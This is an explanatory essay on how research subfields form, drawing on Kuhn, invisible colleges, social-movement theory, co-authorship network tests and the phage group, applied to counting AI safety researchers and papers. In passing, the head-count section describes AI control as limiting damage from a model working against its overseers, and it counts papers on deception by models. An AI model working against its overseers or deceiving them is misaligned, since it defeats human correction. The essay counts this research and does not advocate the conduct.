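# How new research subfields in AI safety form, and what keeps them going

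## What a research subfield is and how scholars explain its beginnings

A research subfield is a group of researchers within a larger discipline who share questions and methods. They read mostly the same papers and mostly agree on what counts as good work. Protein chemistry and radio astronomy are examples. A subfield may eventually acquire journals, departments and degrees, but it can exist for years without any of them.

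Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Alignment is the part of it that deals with a system's goals and values. Several subfields have formed within technical AI safety, including mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions, that a training process has gradually adjusted. No programmer chose those numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers therefore look for parts within the network, work out what each part responds to, and alter a part to see how the output changes. The term "mechanistic interpretability" also refers to the community that does this work, so a researcher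 can do mechanistic interpretability without belonging to that community.

Historians, philosophers and sociologists have argued since the early 1960s about how research subfields form. Nearly all their cases come from older sciences, so their findings apply to AI safety only by analogy.

### Kuhn's cycle

The best-known account is Kuhn's (1962). *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* calls an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, a "paradigm" if it is striking enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that the book had also used the word more broadly, for all the concepts, methods and standards that a research community takes for granted. The broader sense is now the usual one.

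A field that has not yet settled on a shared paradigm is pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn's fullest example is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. One group of experimenters took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic phenomena and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. They did real experiments, and most read each other's work, but each group could explain only some of the known effects. Writers in a field like this have to justify their foundations again in every book, and they address much of their writing to rival schools.

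The fluid theorists' idea of bottling the fluid led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then did more than any other argument to win over the next generation, although his theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn considers this normal, because a theory has to look better than its competitors to become a paradigm but never explains everything.

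Once researchers agree on the foundations, they can get on with what Kuhn called normal science. The article *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to doing a crossword, since the researcher expects the puzzle to have a solution that familiar methods can reach. When results do not fit, researchers at first ignore these anomalies or explain them away. If troublesome anomalies pile up, especially ones that cast doubt on equipment that much of the field relies on, researchers lose confidence and the field is in crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm displaces the old one. On balance the new paradigm solves more puzzles, though the community may lose some earlier explanations.

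This account may not fit a small modern subfield well, partly for reasons Kuhn gave himself. He said the pre-paradigm pattern didn't apply to fields, such as biochemistry, that arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. Mechanistic interpretability developed within machine learning, which already had methods and standards, so biochemistry may be a closer precedent for it than the early study of electricity, though this doesn't settle whether it has a paradigm of its own. In the postscript, Kuhn also softened the contrast between immature and mature fields, saying that even the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms of a sort, and that a field matures when it gains a better kind that identifies challenging puzzles and supplies clues to solving them.

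Critics have disputed the role of crisis in Kuhn's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the discovery of the structure of DNA transformed biology without a prior accumulation of anomalies. Kuhn had already softened his claim somewhat, calling crisis only "the usual prelude" to a revolution and acknowledging that a new instrument from one specialty can cause a crisis in another.

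The larger gap is that the cycle describes what a community believes but explains little about how the community formed. Kuhn recognized this in his postscript, where he wrote that a rewritten book would open with the community structure of science. The relevant communities would often be small, with perhaps a hundred people, and a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five. Such groups are hard to find before they are famous. Kuhn's example was the phage group, biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria. To identify them early, a historian would have to look at who attended special conferences, who received draft manuscripts, and who wrote to or cited whom.

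### Invisible colleges

Several sociologists were by then doing roughly that. An invisible college is an informal network of researchers who exchange results directly, before or outside formal publication. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed models of scientific growth at the start of the 1960s. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Diana Crane (1989) recalls that Price gathered a handful of younger researchers, including her and Nicholas Mullins, for a conference in his office to encourage work on the subject. They wanted to know whether scientists in a research area formed social groups in any meaningful sense or simply read each other's papers. Mullins later described the stages through which such groups pass.

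Crane's main study, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, covered 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. It defined an invisible college as a communication network among a subgroup of the researchers in an area. Crane tested the idea by asking scientists about their contacts. They named people who had never published in the area as often as people who had, so direct ties alone gave little sign of a distinct group. When Crane also counted indirect ties, links to one or more of the most productive scientists connected the less productive ones into a single large network.

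The early arrivals also seem to have supplied a large share of the new ideas. In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969) report an analysis of twenty-five years of publications on one research problem in sociology (Crane-Hervé is Diana Crane). About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 percent of the authors had published. This does not necessarily mean that the early authors were more talented, because people who reach a topic first have more left to introduce, and later authors who refine an idea do not get credit for an innovation.

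Crane called the general model "highly speculative" and wrote that the data were very limited and that the empirical studies behind the model each looked at a single moment, although the model described change over time. Crane also thought that later research had mostly supported the model. According to the entry from Quality Research International, the idea of invisible colleges does not explain why or how they arise. Its users tend to assume that rapid growth requires an invisible college and then infer the college from the growth, which is circular.

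### Movements that meet resistance

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, asked under what social conditions a new research programme is likely to emerge, gain prestige and become reasonably stable. They borrowed much of their answer from the study of social movements. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a more or less coherent research programme against resistance from other scholars. Such a movement needs organisation and lasts for a limited time. It is also political in the modest sense that its success would shift attention, posts and money from some people to others.

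The theory applies only to new topics that meet resistance. A topic that everybody welcomes can become a subfield without ever having been a movement.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions. The example of Harold Garfinkel below comes from their article; the others come from elsewhere.

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Garfinkel, a sociologist, rejected the approach of Talcott Parsons, then the leading theorist in American sociology, and the result was ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make sense of everyday life. The reading notes *R5* (2023), which summarise the article, also give the reasoning: breaking with the mainstream is risky, and established scholars have the freedom and resources to take the risk.
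- A movement is more likely to succeed when its members can get hold of key resources, such as jobs, funding, prestige and places to publish. In the 1970s American universities began to create degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies. A degree programme brings teaching posts, and scholars with posts can train successors.
- A movement is more likely to succeed the more access it has to local sites where members and possible recruits meet regularly, such as laboratories, departments, conferences and research retreats. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, describe one. Joshua Lederberg, an undergraduate at Columbia in the early 1940s who cared little for classical genetics, met the assistant professor Francis Ryan there, and Ryan won Lederberg over to the new biochemical kind.
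- Success depends on whether members frame their ideas in a way that resonates with the concerns of people already in the field. The philosopher Daniel Little suggests an illustration from Germany between the wars, where a few reactionary authors caught a prevailing mood of pessimism and seem to have influenced the social sciences of the period.

None of these is a law. They hold other things being equal, and each concerns what makes an outcome more or less likely.

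In July 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview in which Muehlhauser described the theory's propositions as promising in light of the known cases but "merely a starting point". Frickel did not object, and said of the theory's practical use that the "product" was still under development. Most follow-up work had added to the framework rather than challenged it. The framework rests on case studies, which Frickel said give rich detail about a single instance but by design do not produce general knowledge. Frickel wanted to compare movements to learn whether they arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, and whether they come in waves, as political protests do. But nobody had a systematic way to identify and count movements across fields and decades.

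In the same interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In his view, a good idea is necessary but not enough, and the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held instead that the side that solves more puzzles almost always wins a scientific dispute, and he derided people who saw only interests and power in such disputes. Even many case studies will not settle this disagreement, because the groups that won usually had both some organisation and some good results, and a historian can emphasise either.

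Little (2014), in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, raised a different objection, about the kind of explanation the theory provides. Frickel and Gross list conditions that favour a movement, and their article insists that researchers must specify mechanisms, the steps by which a condition produces the outcome. Little found few concrete mechanisms in the article, though it sketches some, such as how a grievance makes people ready to join something new. Little thought "general theory" was too large a name for some generalisations about helpful circumstances.

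The Columbia example shows how a condition differs from a mechanism. Access to local recruiting sites is a helpful condition. In Zuckerman and Lederberg's account, the mechanism was a series of specific actions. Ryan told Lederberg about recent experiments in biochemical genetics, gave him laboratory space, and helped arrange an association with Edward Tatum, a rising figure in the area. Tatum could then offer research materials, fellowship support and entry to the field's invisible college. Someone who wanted to start a subfield could try to copy those steps, which are much easier to copy than "access to local sites".

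### A discovery that waited

Lederberg's story also bears on a simpler explanation, that fields begin when the techniques are ready. Zuckerman and Lederberg called a discovery postmature if scientists, looking back, are surprised that nobody made it sooner. To qualify, scientists must have been able to make the discovery earlier with the methods they had, understand it at the time, and see why it mattered.

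Their case is genetic recombination in bacteria, or bacterial sex, which Lederberg and Tatum discovered in 1946. The experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, because by then Browning had used drug resistance as a marker for picking out particular bacteria, an early version of the technique the later discovery relied on. The discovery was therefore up to 38 years late.

Nobody looked for sexual reproduction in bacteria, because nearly everyone thought that bacteria reproduced only by splitting. Ferdinand Cohn had classed them in the 1870s as primitive plants that reproduce this way, and gave them a name that means "fission fungi". After Robert Koch introduced his method of growing pure cultures in 1881, bacteriologists came to dread contamination and to treat any report of variation in a culture as a sign of sloppy work, so careful researchers avoided the subject. The division of labour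 added to the neglect, since bacteriologists mainly studied disease and geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could easily observe. Martinus Beijerinck in Delft had most of what the discovery needed, including early selective culture methods and a good knowledge of plant hybrids, but he did not look because he also believed that bacteria only split.

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA could transform one type of bacterium into another, which made the question of how bacteria pass on genes important. Looking for recombination in bacteria still required people who could risk failing, because only about one strain of *E. coli* in twenty shows it with the techniques of 1946, and a negative result would have proved nothing. Lederberg was a medical student by then, with no thesis to produce, and Tatum had other projects running. Lederberg reached Yale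 in March 1946, and the two found recombination early in May.

This case calls for caution because Lederberg made the discovery himself, and he and Zuckerman describe postmaturity as "retrospective conjecture". They also note that Browning worked on a different organism and got a negative result. Moreover, this is a single case, and it concerns a discovery rather than a whole field. Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the view that feasibility suffices, even if the feasible date is moved to the 1920s or 1930s. Zuckerman and Lederberg suggest, more tentatively, that scientists tend to be slow to take up problems that look unimportant or unworkable when they first appear, or that belong to no discipline. They also think that high-risk problems are taken up either by well-established scientists or by marginal ones with little to lose. This is hard to reconcile with Frickel and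 Gross's emphasis on complaints from high-status scientists, since Lederberg had almost no status in 1945.

### Histories, networks and memories

All these accounts rest on a few kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead in its own way. Participants remember motives and conversations that archives don't record, but later events affect how they remember them. Zuckerman and Lederberg checked recollections against documents from the time because memoirs are prone to "unconscious falsification". Researchers can use data on who writes with, cites or talks to whom to identify a group that its own members have not noticed, but they can learn little from it about why people joined.

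A worse problem with histories is that historians mostly write about fields that survived. Scientists contribute to this bias themselves. Kuhn observed that when a paradigm wins, the remaining holdouts "are simply read out of the profession", and its members afterwards ignore their work. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential electrician in mid-eighteenth-century continental Europe, yet Franklin reported that he lived to be the last of his sect apart from one pupil. Textbook writers then tell the story from the winners' side.

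Studying only successful subfields can mislead historians. Suppose they examine ten and find that all ten began as a tight group around one energetic leader. If ninety failed attempts began the same way but nobody wrote them up, having such a group does not distinguish success from failure. Frickel and Gross drew on negative cases as well as positive ones, which is a strength of their article. But they chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how often each condition goes with success.

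Broader comparisons of the kind Frickel asked for are still uncommon. One, from Linköping University, uses digital records of individual scientists' funding, research and social ties to follow 22 areas of biological research in Britain, Germany and the United States from 1750 to the twentieth century. It found that scientists and administrators treated success in the academic job market as the main sign of an area's future value. Attention, money and prestige went to areas where competition for jobs was already most intense. The researchers conclude that academic science is good at fostering ideas close to its existing strengths and may overlook unusual ones.

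Frickel and Gross treat access to resources as a cause of success, but the Linköping results suggest that much of the causation runs the other way, with money arriving once an area already looks successful. Finding that thriving subfields are well funded therefore doesn't show that funding made them thrive. The 22 areas are also a selective sample, because a study built on records of funding and careers will tend to miss attempts that ended before anyone was paid.

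## How to measure whether a field has formed

Researchers in the same field tend to write papers together, and each paper permanently lists its authors, so a historian can study how a field formed without relying on its members' memories. Luís Bettencourt of the Santa Fe Institute and David Kaiser of MIT turned this idea into a test. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) applied it to nine fields, from string theory to bird flu. Counting researchers and papers is easier, but it measures only a field's size, and a topic can attract a thousand people who have no connection to each other.

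### The co-authorship test

Bettencourt and Kaiser consider a topic a field once chains of joint papers connect most of its authors, because they think collaboration spreads this widely only once researchers share questions, concepts and methods. To apply this test, researchers compile a list of the topic's papers from database searches and build a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. A new field's network usually consists of small, separate clusters, which join up as people publish with members of other groups. The sign that a field has formed is the appearance of a giant component, a single cluster that contains most of the authors.

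They also found that the networks grow in a regular way. If N is the number of authors so far and E is the total number of links between them, then

E = E0 × N^α

where E0 and α are constants that they estimate separately for each field. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per author is 2E/N, which works out as

2E0 × N^(α−1)

If α equals 1, this average stays the same as people join. If α is greater than 1, the network gets denser as it grows. With an α of 1.36, for example, each doubling of the number of authors raises the average by about 28 percent. The giant component appears when the average passes a critical value, which differs from field to field.

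String theory has an E0 of 0.09 and an α of 1.36, and it reached its transition at 915 authors. Raising 915 to the power 0.36 gives about 11.6, and multiplying that by 2 × 0.09 gives about 2.1 links per author. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted the links directly and got 2.0.

They describe E as the number of links per author, which must be a slip, because each string theorist would then have had about 960 links in a field of 915 people. Bettencourt and Kaiser's earlier report on the same research, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), correctly gives E as the total number of links.

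The idea of a critical value comes from percolation theory in physics. If each pair of neighbouring points on a large grid is joined with some fixed probability, low probabilities produce small, separate clusters. Above a certain probability, a single cluster spans the whole grid. To find the equivalent moment in a real field, Bettencourt and Kaiser track the share of authors in the largest cluster and how much the other clusters vary in size, which peaks around the time the giant component starts to form. The change is less sharp than in the theory because real fields are finite.

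| Field | α | Authors at the transition | Links per author, from the formula | Links per author, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4.39 | 4.01 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
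| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |

The largest critical size is about 350 times the smallest, so no single threshold, such as two hundred people, applies to every field. Sustainability science draws on many disciplines, which may be why its authors took so long to connect. The critical size for H5N1 influenza, eighteen authors, is hard to interpret because one or two papers could link that many people.

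The formula is also less reliable near the transition than the string theory example suggests. Bettencourt and Kaiser write that it tends to underestimate the number of links in small networks, but in their results it overestimates the number for five of the nine fields, and by more than a factor of two for prions and H5N1. It is better to count the links directly.

Even the critical sizes are uncertain. *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, an earlier draft by Bettencourt and Kaiser covering seven of the fields, puts the transition in string theory at 79 authors instead of 915, and in nanotechnology at 5,605 instead of 1,460. Both versions give the same total numbers of papers and authors for these two fields.

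Bettencourt and Kaiser make a more ambitious claim, which they call universality. They argue that scientific fields of any size approach their transitions in mathematically the same way, just as water and carbon dioxide approach boiling in the same way even though they boil at different temperatures. One set of three exponents fits all nine fields reasonably well. They call this evidence suggestive, since the data near the transition were limited and noisy for most of the fields. One of the three exponents also fell from 0.35 in the draft to 0.13 in the later version.

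If the fit is right, a field at its transition looks like a string of tight clusters, each weakly tied to the next. The clusters would then be connected by a few people who publish with two groups. The 2008 report suggests that many of them are postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates, who move every few years and write papers at each place. Postdoctoral jobs last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, and the biomedical networks grew denser more slowly, as this explanation would predict. Bettencourt and Kaiser describe the idea as preliminary.

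### Cold fusion

*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) included cold fusion, a notorious failure, among its eight fields to check that the test did not pass every field. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can take place in a simple apparatus near room temperature. According to the figures in the 2008 report, it had 1,637 authors and 871 publications by 2005, which is more authors than eight of the nine fields in the table needed. Its α was 0.99 ± 0.02, so the average number of links per author did not rise as people joined, and no giant component formed. The other seven fields grew denser, though H5N1 influenza, with an α of 1.05, did so only slightly. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that cold fusion remained a collection of small, disparate efforts because it never had a solid proof of principle.

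Cold fusion is only one case, and the researchers picked it because they already knew how it had turned out. Its collaboration network might also have stayed sparse whatever the merits of the idea, because once most physicists had dismissed it, those who still worked on it had few people to collaborate with.

Quantum computing is a better comparison because the same field can be compared before and after 1994–95. Before then, it had no common conceptual framework, and its collaboration network grew slightly without becoming denser. The network began to grow denser after new quantum algorithms appeared. This fits the view that shared ideas make wide collaboration possible, though an influx of people and money after the algorithms could have had a similar effect.

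Passing the test does not prove that a topic is a field. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that very large networks, such as those of all American patents, can go through similar transitions without being a single area of research. They add that the teams behind Broadway musicals seem to have done so too. They conclude that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

### Tests on more fields

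Eight or nine hand-picked fields are too few to support a universal claim. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tried the test on fifty topics in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. A program found the topics by sorting 189,000 preprints according to the words that occur together. It used only titles and abstracts, so it could not have grouped papers by who wrote them. Citron and Way then built a co-authorship network for each topic.

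A large cluster of authors can be treelike or dense. In a treelike cluster, single links connect the groups, and the average distance between authors keeps growing as more people join. In a dense one, that distance rises at first and then falls, because authors in far-apart groups start to work together. Of the fifty topics studied, twenty-two formed a dense large cluster, seventeen formed a treelike one, and eleven formed none. These counts come from the full list of results; the article's text gives the last number as nine, which would not bring the total to fifty. Papers drawn at random from the same archive did not produce the pattern.

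One of the eleven was an accidental but useful test case. The program had grouped review articles because they share words such as "review" and "discuss". Their authors were not working on a common research problem, and their network never joined up.

Some of the other failures came from missing data. Citron and Way repeated the analysis on 660,000 articles from the Web of Science, a commercial database with better coverage of experimental work. Ten topics that had fallen short the first time formed a dense giant component, bringing the total to 32 of the 50 topics in at least one of the two databases. A fragmented network may therefore just mean that the researcher has not found all the papers.

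The result also depends on how long a link lasts. Most studies keep every link forever, so two people who wrote one paper together in 1993 still count as connected in 2015. When Citron and Way let links lapse after two or five years without a new joint paper, many giant components formed much more slowly or not at all. The quantum computing component survived with a five-year limit, which suggests that its members kept working together.

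*Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (Anderson, Crespi and Sayre, 2018) tracks coauthorship in physics education research, a small field that studies how people learn physics. The field had 760 authors in its three main American outlets between 1981 and 2010. The largest cluster held 12 percent of the authors in the network for the 1980s and 1990s, and 68 percent in the network for the 2000s. Most of the increase came suddenly in 2004–2005.

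Before the jump, the share of papers with more than one author rose abruptly from 53 percent to nearly 80 percent in about 1997, as the field was starting its own conference. New graduate programmes also produced students who moved to other universities and kept writing with their old supervisors, and established researchers began to work with each other. Fifteen years into the data, fewer than a tenth of the links joined two people who had both published in the field before, and by the late 2000s about half did. Anderson and colleagues think the conference may have helped, but they had no attendance records to check.

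They reject the simpler explanation that the field just got bigger. They argue that if researchers had kept collaborating at the same rate, the network's density, meaning the share of all possible links that exist, would have fallen. This reasoning is faulty, because Bettencourt and Kaiser found that density also falls in successful fields. But the conclusion still holds in their simple model. At a constant rate of collaboration, the average number of links per author would have stayed flat, and that average has to rise for a field to form.

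Anderson and colleagues also collected figures for mature disciplines. The largest cluster held 93 percent of authors in biomedicine and 89 percent in astrophysics, but only 53 percent in sociology and 45 percent in management research. Management research is an established field, so a threshold of half the authors can't apply to every field. Because disciplines differ in how often people write alone, a researcher should compare a new subfield with its parent discipline.

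### What the test misses

Co-authorship networks include only published work. Two researchers who exchange drafts every week but never co-author a paper have no link, so the network leaves out most of what goes on in an invisible college. Bettencourt and Kaiser expect that data on informal exchange would show a similar transition, but they had no such data. In a field that publishes much of its work as single-author blog posts, the giant component could appear years after the community forms.

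Long author lists can make a field look more connected than it is. In a co-authorship network, a paper with five authors creates ten links, and a paper with fifty creates 1,225. In a field of two hundred people, the larger paper would put a quarter of the field into a single cluster, even though many of its authors might never have spoken to each other. A company that credits everyone who worked on a project will therefore look like a closer community than a university department that credits three people per paper.

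Author names also cause errors. Bettencourt and Kaiser identified authors by first initial and surname, which merges different people. When Citron and Way tried the same rule, they got implausibly prolific authors such as "h kim", who joined unrelated clusters. Their main analysis used full names, which splits one person into several whenever the spelling varies.

The test also can't show whether the science is right. A large and closely connected community can share a mistake. Bacteriologists before Lederberg, for example, assumed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting.

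### Counting people in AI safety

Nobody appears to have published this test for AI safety as a whole or for mechanistic interpretability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) comes closest. It uses co-authorship to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers, but does not test for the appearance of a giant component.

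Anyone who ran the test on interpretability would need a comparison group. Machine-learning researchers already write many papers together, so interpretability researchers might form a giant component simply because they belong to machine learning. Random samples like Citron and Way's could be used to check whether interpretability researchers are more closely connected than people who wrote an equal number of randomly chosen machine-learning papers.

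The only measures available for now are counts. The most detailed head count comes from a forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The post lists 70 organisations and estimates the technical safety staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, with "an intuitive guess" as the final step.

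The doubling is uncertain because the 2022 figure of 300 people comes from an older and shorter list. In the 2025 list, the organisations founded by 2022 add up to 386 people, but this is probably too high for 2022 because the list counts every organisation at its present size from the day it was founded. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. If the 2025 total is right, the workforce grew by between about 50% and 100% in three years.

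That total may be too low. One reader noted that the author's estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) to over 100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The reader reasoned that if the author keeps finding people who were already in the field, the current figure could be short by 50 to 100 percent. The author replied that the new list covered more organisations and that the method for past years had changed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. When readers on a second forum named organisations missing from the 2025 post, the author said the search had not found them. Readers of the 2022 post had found overcounts, including a person counted at two institutes.

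The list assigns each organisation to a single category, so it gives only a rough split by subfield. Interpretability has 122 people, about a fifth of the total and close to the hundred or so that Kuhn had in mind for a typical research community. But that figure includes all 40 people listed at Anthropic, some of whom work on other things, and leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is listed under miscellaneous research. Three organisations that specialise in evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave, together have 100 people. AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its overseers, has 11.

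The networks for prions and cosmological inflation joined up at sizes below 122, and the one for quantum computing joined up at a larger size, so a total of 122 doesn't show whether interpretability has passed its own transition.

The number of people in AI safety also depends heavily on who is counted. At the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller covered, 9,634 authors published on safety but not ethics between 2020 and 2025, about sixteen times the head count of full-time staff. Only 1,233 had written more than one safety paper. Most of the others were probably students or machine-learning researchers who worked on the subject once. Roytburg and Miller also used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, a model's ability to handle unusual or hostile inputs.

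### Counting papers

Paper counts require less guesswork about individuals. The broadest count for AI safety, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers as a share of the total | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
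| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold over this period, so the share is the better guide. It rose about 25-fold, most sharply between 2023 and 2024.

A language model sorted every paper in the count, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation methods. The boundary between the first and last classes is blurred, so a stricter or looser definition of safety would change the totals. It would probably not remove the trend, unless researchers have become more willing to describe ordinary work as safety research, which can't be ruled out from titles and abstracts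 alone.

The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Interpretability has the most papers over the whole period (657), followed by alignment training (457). Robustness to deliberately misleading inputs was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on deception by models, and monitoring all grew from almost nothing, but each still has fewer than 60 papers. Control has nine, and work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a problem they want to study, has five.

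These figures depend as much on where people publish as on what they work on. In the 2025 head count, nearly as many people work on evaluations as on interpretability, but dangerous-capability tests have only 55 conference papers, compared with 657 for interpretability. Evaluators publish much of their work as reports, and other safety researchers use workshops, preprints and blogs, none of which appear in the paper count.

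Most of the recent growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to such an organisation or to one of its funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The search missed some links, but probably too few to change this conclusion. Many machine-learning researchers now write papers on safety without belonging to the community that started the subject. A co-authorship test would help show whether they work with its members, which these totals can't.

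Counts of mechanistic interpretability alone are much smaller, because they miss work that doesn't use the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched a database and found three publications that used it in 2022, nine in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) labelled 80,814 papers from five AI conferences by keyword and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, an increase from about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of all papers.

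Khanbayov and Kurban also asked whether a topic's early growth predicts a later surge. They flagged topics that were new, fast-growing, present at three or more of the conferences and still fairly small. Of the 71 topics that met these conditions in 2022, 19 (27 percent) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5 percent of all the topics they followed. Tripling is less impressive than it sounds, because the five conferences together more than doubled in size over those years. The rule missed 11 topics that did triple, including interpretability, which had been around too long to count as new.

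Mechanistic interpretability met the conditions in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. But about three-quarters of the topics they flagged in 2022 did not subsequently triple.

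## Small groups and the people who organise them

Paper counts show how fast a subject grew, but not who persuaded others to work on it. Historians know a good deal about who did this for the phage group, the biologists and physicists who studied phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and helped found molecular biology. The group began with two people in 1940. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins later used its history to build a general model of how research specialties develop.

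### The phage group

Max Delbrück was a German theoretical physicist who wanted to know what genes physically are. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, suited the question because they multiply fast, with some 200 coming out about half an hour after one infects a bacterium. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), Delbrück took a junior job teaching physics in Nashville in 1940, after the war had cut off his return to Berlin. He had no biology students, but the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology.

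Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee, was studying phages in New York and had admired Delbrück's work on genes for years. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Genetics Lessons from Bacteriophage, 1938-1944*, the two first met at a physics conference on 30 December 1940. They spent New Year's Day in Luria's laboratory and agreed to work together the next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Luria later said they were probably the only two people interested in phages from the point of view of molecular biology.

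Their most famous experiment needed both of them. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few cells survive, and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the phage made those cells resistant, or they had already mutated. In 1943 Luria, watching people play a slot machine at a party, saw how to tell which. He would grow many separate cultures from a few cells each, expose them all to phage, and count the resistant colonies. If contact caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of surviving, and the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If mutation came first, a mutant that arose g generations before the exposure would leave 2^g resistant descendants. Most cultures would have few or no resistant colonies, and an occasional one would have a very large number, like a slot machine's jackpot.

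Luria found jackpots, cultures with far more resistant bacteria than the rest, so the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the phage. Delbrück had worked out the mathematics within two weeks of hearing the idea. Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, quotes their paper's note on how they divided the work: "Theory by M.D., experiments by S.E.L."

The third member was Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Delbrück and Luria had read his papers, and Delbrück invited him to Nashville for a few days early in 1943. Hershey liked solitude, so Delbrück joked that the group now consisted of two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

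Most other phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, so they couldn't build on one another's measurements. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) calls a "phage treaty". Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and on one host, strain B of the bacterium *E. coli*.

Delbrück still needed students. Mullins thought Delbrück's advantage over similar scientists was realising, in the early 1940s, that the usual route would not bring him enough of them in time to keep up the momentum of the first discoveries. Delbrück therefore started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. The National Academy of Sciences and Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* date it to 1945, but Quality Research International gives 1946. Applicants for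 the first course had to pass a test on arithmetic with large numbers, calculus and exponential functions. The course was made possible by the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, a geneticist who had himself switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages.

The course ran for 26 years and taught well over 400 people. Of the 130 or so who took it in the first ten years, at least 30, or nearly one in four, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. The course was probably not the only reason, since many of them presumably took it because they were already interested.

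Delbrück also organised meetings. Only eight people came to the first, in 1947. That year he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he could at last recruit students directly. The memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* compares his laboratory there to the Vatican and the summers at Cold Spring Harbor to pilgrimages to Mecca. Up to 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. According to Cobb (2013), 272 people attended the 1953 Cold Spring Harbor symposium on viruses, though some attendees worked on viruses that Delbrück's group did not study.

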